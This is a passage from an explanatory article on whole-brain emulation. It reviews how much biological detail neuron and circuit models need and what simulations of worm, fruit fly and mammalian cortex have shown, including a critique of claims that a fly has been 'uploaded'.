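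Most of the extra complexity came from NMDA receptors. These respond to a neurotransmitter but pass much more current if the surrounding membrane's voltage is already raised, so neighbouring synapses can amplify one another. A single branch of a dendrite can therefore respond to a combination of inputs in a way that adding up their separate effects would not predict.

ELSC's *In the Spotlight* equates the network to 600 to 900 of the simple units used in AI. ELSC is the brain research centre at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem where the team works. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that the network has 9.2 million adjustable parameters and that four layers do almost as well as seven. The detail needed also depends on what the copy has to match. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes earlier work by Poirazi and Mel, who used only two layers to predict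 a pyramidal neuron's average firing rate rather than its output at each millisecond.

Human neurons may be harder to copy than those of rats. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) reports that a modelled human neuron from the upper layers of the cortex could produce about 25 separate NMDA-driven spikes in its dendrites at once, compared with 14 in a similar rat neuron. Some human dendrites also respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. It is unclear how much of this ability the brain uses.

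This result is encouraging for Hanson because a modeller can replace thousands of equations with what he asks for, a rule that maps inputs to outputs. *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) discusses using such replacements to speed up simulations of large circuits.

But a score of 99.1 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because most milliseconds contain no spike. Beniaguev and colleagues set their simpler network, which copied the integrate-and-fire neuron, to predict a spike in 0.2 per cent of the milliseconds that had none. That comes to about two false spikes a second, though many were probably real spikes predicted slightly too early or too late. More importantly, both networks copied models rather than living cells, so if the detailed model lacks a process that matters in a real neuron, the network will lack it too.

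### Circuits that work with different numbers

Simulations of a lobster neural circuit provide some evidence about whether a copy needs the right value for every parameter. The circuit is a small group of neurons that produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of bursts that drives muscles in the lobster's stomach. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simplified it to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths and each neuron five or six possible sets of ion channels, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

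They compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters. About 20 per cent of the simulated circuits produced bursts in the right order. In a stricter test, 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, had to fall within the range found in real animals, and 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent, passed. Those circuits varied widely. In one pair with nearly identical rhythms, every conductance the team compared differed by at least a factor of three. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength in the range tested, provided the other parameters had suitable values. The seventh had to be weak in almost every case, as it is in real lobsters.

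Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether searching a database of models can show how real circuits are built. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, tested the idea in living neurons and found that synapses can compensate for differences in how excitable the neurons are.

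Many combinations of parameters work in the lobster circuit, but almost 98 per cent of those that Prinz and colleagues tried did not. The result therefore does not show that brains tolerate errors in their parameters, though people sometimes read it that way. If a modeller chose the parameters of two such circuits at random, both would work about once in 2,000 attempts. Real neurons seem to find good combinations by adjusting themselves, making more of one ion channel when they have too little of another. To get a working combination, a modeller could measure every parameter accurately, give the model a similar ability to adjust itself, or fit the parameters to recordings of activity.

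The last option runs into the same problem as fitting a cell's reaction rates, since many different circuits can produce the same rhythm and a recording of it cannot show which one did. Two models that behave alike under normal conditions may behave differently when a neuromodulator changes several parameters at once. Prinz and colleagues expected that fewer combinations of parameters would work if the circuit also had to respond correctly to neuromodulators, but the combinations that pass such a test can still vary widely.

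### Neuromodulators and glia

The neuroscientist Srikanth Ramaswamy calls neuromodulators, which act over seconds to minutes, "the master switches in the brain" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). If a neuromodulator made the neuron's synapses in the worked example above pass just 11 per cent more current, the neuron's drive would rise from 18 to 20 millivolts and it would fire 36 times a second instead of 28, with the same wiring and incoming spikes.

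A model can include the effects of neuromodulators without simulating any molecules, by letting a concentration change the drive. Ramaswamy thinks AI engineers can likewise turn these effects into equations without reproducing the chemistry. But modellers need to know how much of each neuromodulator is present in each place and which receptors each neuron has, and these measurements are lacking. Location can matter a good deal, since molecules released from different branches of the same neuron can affect whether a mouse runs or stops. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recordings of neuromodulators are still sparse, and that most brain models leave neuromodulators out.

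Scientists know even less about how much detail a model needs for glia, the brain's supporting cells. Some glia remove neurotransmitter and potassium from the space around neurons after they fire. A model could represent this removal as a fixed rate, but that would leave out how glia respond to neuromodulators and can influence synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues list glia among the features whose importance for emulation nobody has established.

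### What a brain has to keep to remember

Jones objected that even a perfect wiring map of a dead brain would lack its electrical state, its differences in ion concentration and the current activity of its molecules. For long-term memory, evidence from surgery answers this objection fairly well. In some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient deeply and stop the circulation, and the brain's electrical activity ceases, but patients can still recall old memories afterwards. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, cite this as evidence that such memories depend on lasting structure rather than continuous activity. They also describe experiments in which drugs that stop cells from making proteins disrupt a memory if an animal receives them during or soon after training, but do not affect recall if it receives them six or more days later.

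It is harder to say which structure holds the memory. Synaptic strength is the leading candidate. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, found that most studies supported it but that conclusive proof was missing. Other candidates include chemical marks on proteins and DNA, the number of ion channels in a neuron, the insulation around axons, and the mesh of molecules that surrounds some neurons. When some mature neurons become cold, their dendritic spines disappear, then return in the same places when the neurons warm up. This suggests that something other than the visible shape of a synapse records where the spines were.

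Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists. Of those who answered, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular details. But a majority also thought that reading a memory from a static brain would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. These views are compatible because the strength of a synapse depends partly on how many receptors it contains, so measuring it may require counting molecules.

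The survey also asked how likely it is that a well-preserved brain would still hold enough information to decode at least some memories. The median answer was 41 per cent, but the answers clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent. These are opinions, and only 12 per cent of the memory specialists and 7 per cent of the other scientists contacted replied. Still, the split in their answers shows that the field has not reached agreement.

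A snapshot of the brain is enough to read an old memory, but a copy that keeps running must also form new ones. At many synapses, learning begins when NMDA receptors let calcium into the cell. The calcium activates enzymes, which add receptors to the synapse or remove them, and over hours the neuron makes new proteins to keep the change. Modellers usually replace all this with a rule that adjusts a synapse's strength according to the recent spikes on both sides of it, which may be adequate for simulating an hour of activity.

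Small faults in the rule can add up over years, especially if they are consistent. If a model strengthens a synapse by 0.1 per cent a day more than it should, the synapse will be 38 times too strong after ten years. If the daily errors were random instead, as often too high as too low, the typical error after ten years would be only about 6 per cent. Real neurons have mechanisms that correct their own strength and excitability, which would limit the damage, but a copy has these only if its makers include them.

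### What a copy could leave out

Some processes in a neuron affect its signals only slowly. The number of ion channels in its membrane hardly changes in ten seconds, so a modeller simulating that period can measure it once and treat it as fixed. A model that has to run for years must calculate how the number changes. In Hanson's terms, it may be safe to ignore r for a while, but parts of r keep altering the rule h. The table gives a rough judgement for each kind of detail.

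| Detail | For seconds of activity | For learning over years |
|---|---|---|
| Position of every molecule | Dispensable | Probably dispensable, if a few numbers per synapse can replace it |
| Breakdown of sugar and routine repair | Dispensable in a healthy brain | Mostly dispensable |
| Wiring and synaptic strengths | Necessary | Necessary, with rules for how they change |
| Dendrites and NMDA receptors | Necessary for exact timing, less so for average rates | Probably necessary, since the receptors help to control learning |
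| Neuromodulators | Often possible to hold at a fixed level | Necessary |
| Gene activity and new proteins | Dispensable | Necessary in some simplified form |
| Neurons' adjustment of their own excitability | Dispensable if the parameters are right | Necessary |
| Glia | Probably possible to treat as a fixed background | Unknown |

Hanson is probably close to right about short periods. Levels 4 and 5 of the ladder, with some neuromodulators added, may be enough to reproduce seconds of activity if someone has measured the parameters. Jones's objection is stronger for a copy that must learn as a person does, because that copy would need at least part of level 6 and some of level 7, though nothing so far shows that it would need every molecule.

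Nobody has tested this properly in a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, fish larvae and flies. In animals this small, researchers could record the activity, wiring and molecules of the same individual, and then find out which details a model needs to behave as the animal did.

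## What have simulations of worm and fly nervous systems shown?

Biologists published a nearly complete wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986. The worm has only 302 neurons, but nobody has built a simulation of its nervous system that researchers accept as an emulation. The fruit fly has more than 400 times as many neurons, and researchers finished mapping its brain only in 2024. Still, they have used a very simple model based on that map to make many correct predictions about real flies.

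### Why the worm is still an open problem

Attempts to simulate the worm date back to a 1991 model of how it crawls, according to the magazine Asterisk. In 2004, a group at Hiroshima University released a model of the worm's motor circuits that reacted to virtual pokes on the head but did little else. The group didn't know the neurons' electrical properties, so they used machine learning to find values that made the simulated worm react to a poke like a real one. As with the lobster circuit, values that produce the right behaviour may be quite different from those in the real worm.

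The map also combined data from five worms, and it had gaps. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) reports that many connections in the ventral cord, a bundle of nerves along the worm's belly, were missing. Earlier researchers had filled them in by assuming that some neurons were representative of others.

A more serious problem is that a wiring map doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another or, in many cases, whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory. For decades, researchers measured these effects mainly by patch clamping, which involves attaching an electrode to each neuron by hand. The practical limit is about three neurons at once, according to Asterisk.

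David Dalrymple, a researcher at MIT, planned to get around this with optogenetics, a technique for controlling neurons with light. He wanted to disturb the neurons of living worms many thousands of times and record what happened. In 2011 he wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020, but he gave up the project in 2012.

### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

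A Princeton University group later ran an experiment of this kind, described in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). They engineered worms whose neurons fire when hit by purple light and glow more brightly when active. They held each worm still, aimed a brief pulse of light at one neuron every 30 seconds, and recorded how the others responded. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs (6 per cent), the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

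Randi and colleagues then used the wiring map to predict the responses. A signal can reach a neuron by many indirect routes, so checking whether two neurons share a synapse wasn't enough. They built a model from the map, using the number of synapses as the strength of each connection and gene activity to estimate whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. They then repeated the experiment in the model. Pairs with stronger responses in the model also tended to respond more strongly in real worms. But the model predicted the size of each response less accurately than giving every pair the same average value.

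To check whether the model just had the wrong connection strengths, the team fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, allowing only connections on the map. The fit improved but was still poor, which suggested that some signals were not travelling along the mapped connections.

Neurons can also release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better than those of normal worms, though still not well. The neuron RID has only a few weak synapses onto other neurons. Stimulating it in normal worms strongly affected three types of neuron that, based on the wiring, should not have responded, and in the mutants those responses were weak or absent.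 The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides, and some of the signals arrived in less than a second.

The worms in this experiment were not entirely normal, since the added genes made them crawl at less than a fifth of the usual speed. Some of the mismatch could also come from wrong assumptions in the model about how quickly neurons respond. But the evidence from RID doesn't depend on the model. A simulation that includes only the worm's synapses will therefore miss some of its fast signals, however accurate the synapse measurements are.

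Randi and colleagues also built a simulation directly from the recorded responses. It was better than the wiring-based model at predicting which neurons tend to be active together in an undisturbed worm.

### OpenWorm and the Beijing model

The best-known attempt to simulate a complete worm is OpenWorm, which volunteers and academics started in 2011. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes software that combines simulated neurons with a soft body moving through fluid. A later overview, also titled *OpenWorm* (2018), explains that the project connected the neurons and body so that the worm's movements could affect what its neurons sense. According to Asterisk, OpenWorm has made little progress towards a realistic simulation of the nervous system in the past ten years because the data it needs don't exist.

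Lei Ma's group in Beijing published a more detailed model, BAAIWorm, in December 2024, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. It covers 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, the ones involved in sensing and crawling. The Lifeboat Foundation's *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2025) quotes the team on how they built it. They used data on the neurons' shapes, ion channels, electrical behaviour and connections to build each neuron and link it to the others. The resulting network had the right structure but not realistic activity, so they then optimised it. Connected to a simulated body in three-dimensional surroundings, the model zigzags towards something that attracts it, much as a real worm does.

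This shows that a detailed network can be tuned to produce realistic movement, but the model could still go wrong in conditions it was not tuned for. Schons considers OpenWorm and BAAIWorm remarkable given their small budgets, but describes their behaviour as limited and often inaccurate. Neither learns, although a real worm can learn to associate a smell with an experience.

Modellers have begun to test their models against the Princeton measurements. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) stimulates simulated neurons one at a time and compares their responses with the recorded ones. But *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) acknowledges that its simulations still omit signalling outside synapses.

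Asterisk's article proposes collecting the missing data by using fast microscopes to film the activity of the whole nervous system in thousands of worms as they do many different things. Researchers would then use symbolic regression, a machine-learning method that searches for formulas to fit data, to work out the properties of every neuron and connection. The article doesn't give a price, but Schons estimates that an hour of neural recording costs thousands to tens of thousands of dollars, depending on the animal and method. At that rate, recording a thousand worms for an hour each would cost between a few million and several tens of millions of dollars.

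The plan is still at an early stage, and as of 2025 it had not produced a finished simulation. Schons reports that recordings typically cover about half of a worm's neurons, and that researchers have mapped the wiring of nine worms. Nobody knows how many recordings would be enough, and formulas fitted only to synaptic connections would again miss the signals that neuropeptides carry.

### A simple model of the whole fly brain

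In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues used an earlier version of the diagram to build a model with 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, each described by one equation. Every neuron has the same threshold and time constants, which the team took from earlier research. Whether a neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours depends on which neurotransmitter it releases, which software had already estimated from the microscope images. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses times 0.275 millivolts, a constant that was the only number the team was free to adjust.

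It takes a lot of input to make one of these neurons fire. At rest, a neuron is 7 millivolts below its threshold. A spike at one excitatory synapse adds 0.275 millivolts to the neuron's drive, but the drive fades faster than the membrane can respond, so the voltage rises by only about 0.04 millivolts. Around 160 synapses would have to be active at the same instant to make the neuron fire. If spikes keep arriving at 100 a second, far fewer are needed. The drive fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, so on average each synapse then raises the voltage by

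0.275 × 100 × 0.005 ≈ 0.14 millivolts

and about 51 synapses are enough.

No neurons in the model fire until someone activates one. Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons that taste sugar and looked at which others fired. When a real fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis (its feeding tube), and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. In the model, activating the sugar neurons at 100 spikes a second made MN9 fire every time. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

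They also compared the model with real flies. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 of them did. Four of the other 95 types also did, though the model had predicted they would not. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. That is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent. The stronger evidence is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that worked, when 11 random guesses would have included only one or two.

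Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 per cent held. The figure is 84 per cent without the experiment on the 106 types.

The most convincing predictions are those made before anyone knew the answer. Biologists had suggested that a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e attracts flies to low levels of salt. In the model, these neurons instead inhibited MN9, though they could not fully suppress the response to strong sugar. Experiments on flies confirmed both predictions. The model also made a correct prediction about a separate circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. In this circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate it, although the wiring map alone might suggest that both would, and recordings from flies confirmed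 this.

Some of the model's failures probably come from biology it omits. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but has no such effect in the model. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and it may work by silencing another inhibitory neuron. This can't happen in the model, where every neuron is silent unless something activates it. Another cell type, Usnea, seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. Shiu and colleagues expect their model to do badly wherever background activity or signalling outside synapses matters, and they cite the worm experiment as a warning.

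### Using a task to fill in missing numbers

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, found another way to deal with unmeasured parameters. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of the same type shared the same properties, which left 734 unmeasured parameters, two for each cell type and one for each kind of connection between types. The team kept the fly's wiring fixed and trained the network by adjusting these parameters until it estimated motion in video clips well.

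They trained 50 networks in this way and compared the ten best with results from 26 published studies. Some cells in the fly's visual system respond mainly when a spot gets brighter, others when it gets darker. Biologists already knew which change 32 of the cell types respond to, and the typical prediction of the ten networks was right for all 32. The networks also identified the fly's two best-known types of motion detector, though the team had not trained them on any recordings from flies.

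Predicting the fly's neural activity well required both the detailed wiring and training on the task. Networks with the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers usually predicted which cells responded to brightening or darkening, but were poor at predicting which cells detected motion in which direction. Networks that were trained on the task but included only which cell types connect, not the detailed wiring, predicted the fly's activity poorly.

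This shortcut is promising for emulation because nobody had to measure 734 properties in living flies. But the modellers had to know what the circuit was for. Biologists have studied motion detection in flies for decades and can state the task precisely, which they can't do for most of the human brain. One attraction of Hanson's approach was that it wasn't supposed to require knowing what each circuit does. The 50 networks also ended up with different values for the unknown numbers, so they can't all match the fly's own.

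### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself, and eating, next to an animation of its brain activity. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross calling the simulation the first embodied "whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". Chief executive Michael Andregg posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly", according to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*.

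Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It explains that the team combined models that other researchers had already published, including the one by Shiu, who now works at Eon.

| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Spread of signals from taste and touch neurons through the brain | The connectome, using Shiu and colleagues' model |
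| Activity in the visual system | Lappalainen and colleagues' model; it has little effect on what the fly does |
| Links from a few output neurons to walking speed, turning, grooming and feeding | Earlier research on what those neurons do, with the strengths chosen by hand |
| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Shape and joints of the body | NeuroMechFly, a separate body model based on an X-ray scan of a fly |

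Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns it into commands such as "walk faster" or "turn left". The trained controllers then move the legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, control the legs. Eon's model doesn't include any of them. Preserving Hope points out that the video would look much the same if the brain model were replaced by a short script that made the fly groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

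Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, showed that a virtual fly's walking proves little about the simulated nervous system connected to it. Her team connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body, as The Transmitter reports in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the output of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the virtual fly walked. The walking must have come from the training, because a worm has no legs.

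The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga, one of Lappalainen's co-authors, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body the way Eon's was might also produce a walking fly. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas Eon describes hand-chosen links and controllers trained by imitation. In either case, the connectome doesn't explain how the legs move.

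But the connectome may still affect how Eon's fly behaves. Shiu and colleagues' shuffling test suggests that a randomly wired brain would rarely make the body feed in response to sugar. Eon could scramble the wiring of the complete virtual fly and see whether it still finds food and grooms, but its account doesn't report such a test. Futurism's claim that the model predicts behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy can't replace that test, because the figure appears to come from the experiment on 106 cell types, which did not involve a virtual body.

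Shiu told The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. That seems fair, because Eon's fly doesn't learn, its hunger never changes, and it can do only a handful of things.

More virtual flies appeared in September 2026, after the Janelia Research Campus, with help from Google, released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, the map contains over 166,000 neurons, and software engineers soon used it to play the video game Doom. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how several of these demonstrations worked and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The maker of one, in which a fly plays a rhythm game, said it had been trained too closely on a single song and couldn't play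 others. Some other demonstrations had so much trainable software added that the connectome hardly mattered.

The new map is important because it includes the ventral nerve cord. Modellers can now try to simulate the neurons that Eon replaced with trained controllers. Mineault considers simulating a complete loop, from the senses through an intact connectome to movement, an unsolved research problem.

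Larval zebrafish may provide a better test than a video of a virtual animal. They are transparent, so researchers can record about 80 per cent of their roughly 100,000 neurons at once. Schons describes ZAPBench, a benchmark that tests how well models predict the future activity of more than 70,000 neurons from their past activity. Researchers are also mapping how the recorded neurons are wired together. When they finish, modellers will be able to check a simulation against the recorded activity, neuron by neuron. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expected full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly brains to take another three to eight years.

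### Why did a simple model work better for the fly?

A model with one adjustable number succeeded on the fly, even though decades of work on the much smaller worm had achieved so little. This is partly because researchers tested the two models on different questions. Randi and colleagues wanted to predict the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a neuron would fire or a fly would extend its proboscis, and they warn that their model's exact firing rates are probably wrong. The worm's wiring is also informative on easier questions, since the pairs predicted to respond strongly usually did respond more strongly.

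Shiu and colleagues also chose circuits that favoured their model. Feeding and antennal grooming are innate reactions whose sensory and output neurons are well known. A model with no memories, moods or background activity has a reasonable chance of predicting these reactions correctly. It would do much worse at predicting whether a fly that has just eaten will feed again.

There are probably biological reasons as well. Many of the worm's neurons produce graded signals rather than the all-or-nothing spikes that the fly model assumes. Small errors in a graded signal can pass from neuron to neuron, whereas a spiking neuron's threshold removes some of them. It is also hard to tell from a worm's genes whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory. One worm neuron has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour with an ordinary neurotransmitter, but its overall effect is excitatory because it also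 releases neuropeptides.

Randi and colleagues suggest that drifting neuropeptides may suit the worm because it is so small. The time a molecule takes to drift grows with the square of the distance, so going ten times as far takes about a hundred times as long. A fly's brain is roughly ten times as wide as a worm's head, which makes synapses relatively more useful for fast signals. Flies still use neuropeptides, as Usnea shows, and so do mammals. But the worm may be a worse test case for fast signals in larger brains than you would expect from its small number of neurons.

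Mineault notes that fly brains are wired very similarly from one animal to the next and that this wiring accounts for much of what flies do, while the mammalian cortex depends far more on learning. This similarity let Shiu and colleagues use one fly's wiring map to predict the behaviour of other flies. The same method would not work for a person's memories, which are different in every brain.

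## What do simulations of mammalian cortex show, and how would a faithful copy be recognised?

Shiu and colleagues could build their fly model because they had a wiring map of a whole fly brain, but nobody has such a map for any mammal. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the whole. Anyone simulating a larger piece of mammalian cortex therefore has to make up most of the connections, usually using statistical rules. Teams have done this at very large scales since 2009, but it is hard to say how closely the results resemble a real cortex.

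### IBM's cat-scale model

In November 2009 researchers at IBM announced a simulation bigger than a cat's cortex. *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) describes 1.617 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, running on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory, or only about 16 bytes per synapse. The model treated each neuron as a single compartment with no branches. If the neurons fired once a second on average, the computer needed nearly 11 minutes to simulate one second. The work won the Gordon Bell Prize for supercomputing (Berkeley Lab, *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*).

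Henry Markram, who was simulating rat cortex at the Swiss university EPFL, called IBM's announcement a hoax. He complained that IBM had used "point neurons", which lack branches and detailed ion channels, leaving out 99.999 per cent of the brain, according to The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009). Dharmendra Modha, who led the IBM team, had already said that the model was not as powerful as a cat's brain and described it as a research tool.

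Markram was right that IBM had not simulated a cat's brain, but the main reason was that IBM's team had no map of a cat's wiring to use, not that its simulated neurons lacked branches. Shiu and colleagues' fly model also uses point neurons, which have no branches, but it has a real fly's wiring. IBM's team showed only that a computer could store and update trillions of simulated synapses.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

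Markram had founded his own project, Blue Brain, in 2005. According to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, he promised in a 2009 lecture that there would be a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years.

*Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram et al., 2015) describes a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's somatosensory cortex, the part that deals with touch. The model had about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses, and each neuron was divided into many compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley-style ion channels. Markram's team placed computer-generated neurons at the densities biologists had measured, marked a possible connection wherever an axon came close to a dendrite, and pruned these connections to match experimental data. They reported that the model reproduced a range of laboratory experiments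 without further tuning. When they changed the simulated calcium level, the model switched between synchronised bursts and irregular firing.

By 2024 the project had a model with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that its response to a simulated whisker movement matched recordings to within milliseconds. When the team silenced selected neurons, the model also reproduced results from experiments that used light to silence neurons in animals.

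The team recreated five laboratory experiments but used two of them to calibrate the model, so at most three could be independent tests. They also filled gaps in the rat data with measurements from mice, and used data from adult animals although the model represents a young one. The part of the cortex it represents does not mainly serve the whiskers.

The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac criticised Blue Brain's wiring as realistic only in a statistical sense. Newer data suggest this matters. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* found that neurons with similar responses to videos tend to connect to each other, both within and between areas of the cortex. A rule based on closeness alone leaves out these responses, so it could produce the right number of synapses but connect the wrong neurons.

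The European Union launched the much larger Human Brain Project in 2013, with Markram among its leaders. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening to boycott it. They objected to its management and narrow aims, and many thought it far too early to simulate a human brain. Markram lost his leading role in 2015, and the project turned to brain atlases, medical models and an online research platform called EBRAINS. It ended in 2023, after spending about €600 million, without simulating a human brain in the sense Markram had promised. Blue Brain, which had separate Swiss funding, closed at the end of 2024, and the non-profit Open Brain Institute took over its models and software.

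Supporters of Blue Brain argue that scattered measurements have limited use until someone tries to fit them together. Building a detailed model forces a team to state every assumption and shows which data are missing. Zanichelli and colleagues agree that Blue Brain's methods substantially influenced later models of mouse cortex, and other scientists can download and test part of the 2024 model. These are good arguments for detailed modelling as a research method, but they do not justify the ten-year promise, which depended on measurements that nobody had made.

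### A whole mouse cortex, and a brain's worth of random synapses

In November 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It combined much of the scale of IBM's simulations with much of the detail of Blue Brain's. Each neuron had hundreds of compartments, and one second of activity took up to 32 seconds to simulate, according to GeekWire (2025). Far smaller models at this level of detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

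The neurons are still simplified. Neulite, the program that ran the simulation, uses "perisomatic" models, according to its developers. In the Allen Institute's models of this type, the voltage-sensitive ion channels sit only around the cell body, and the dendrites carry current passively. The simulation also has fewer synapses per neuron, about 2,900 compared with about 4,400 in the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

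The simulated synapses never change, and the model has no neuromodulators and little sensory input. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that running it "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". He presented the result as evidence that the computation is feasible, and estimated that a whole monkey brain would fit on the same machine.

In *CerebroSim*, a Chinese team (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) has since simulated a network the size of a human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They used brain scans to decide how many neurons to put in each of about 20,000 small blocks of tissue and how strongly to connect the blocks. The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire units. The program sets the strength of each synapse at random and never changes it.

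The simulation is far from a copy of anybody's brain, as one of the team's methods for saving memory shows. Instead of storing the synapses, the program can recreate them from a random-number formula each time a neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8 per cent of the usual amount. The method works only because the synapses' strengths are random and fixed. The program would have to store any synapse that changed when a person learned something.

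Feng and colleagues compared "normal" and "epileptic" versions of the model by plotting the spikes of 5,638 neurons. The normal version fired more steadily, as expected. They also acknowledge that the output of such simulations appears not to match fMRI, a type of brain scan that tracks blood flow. They think better models of how neural activity affects blood flow will close the gap. They may be right, but the scans do not yet support the model.

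### Digital twins of the visual cortex

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang and colleagues (2025) used recordings of neural activity instead of wiring data. They trained an artificial neural network to predict how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to films. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the training data was 900 minutes of recordings covering 67,000 neurons. The network receives the film, the mouse's pupil position and its running speed. A shared core, trained on data from eight mice, processes these inputs, and a final layer converts the result into a prediction of each neuron's activity.

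With the shared core, researchers can model a new mouse from a short recording, because only the parts around the core need training. These models predicted activity better than models trained on each mouse alone. They also worked on kinds of image that were absent from the training data. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* lists drifting patterns, noise and moving dots among them. Neuroscientists call such a model a digital twin, and they can test thousands of images on it before choosing a few to show a living mouse.

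As part of the MICrONS project, Wang and colleagues also built a twin of the mouse in which other researchers had mapped a cubic millimetre of cortex. This lets them compare what a neuron responds to with how it is wired. But the twin does not contain that wiring, and the units in its core do not represent particular neurons. It is a very good simulation, as Sandberg and Bostrom define the term.

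A small example shows why the difference matters. Suppose that neuron B always fires at twice the rate of neuron A, and neuron C at six times the rate of A. Two circuits could produce this:

Circuit 1: B = 2A, C = 3B
Circuit 2: B = 2A, C = 6A

If A fires 5 times a second, B fires 10 times and C fires 30 times in either circuit. No number of new films will separate them. But if an experimenter silences B, C stops firing in the first circuit and continues at 30 in the second. A model trained only on recordings could therefore predict every new recording correctly and still be wrong about what happens when someone silences a neuron. (In real tissue, random fluctuations in B would provide some clues, but they would be hard to read with thousands of neurons interacting.)

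### Lifelike activity is weak evidence

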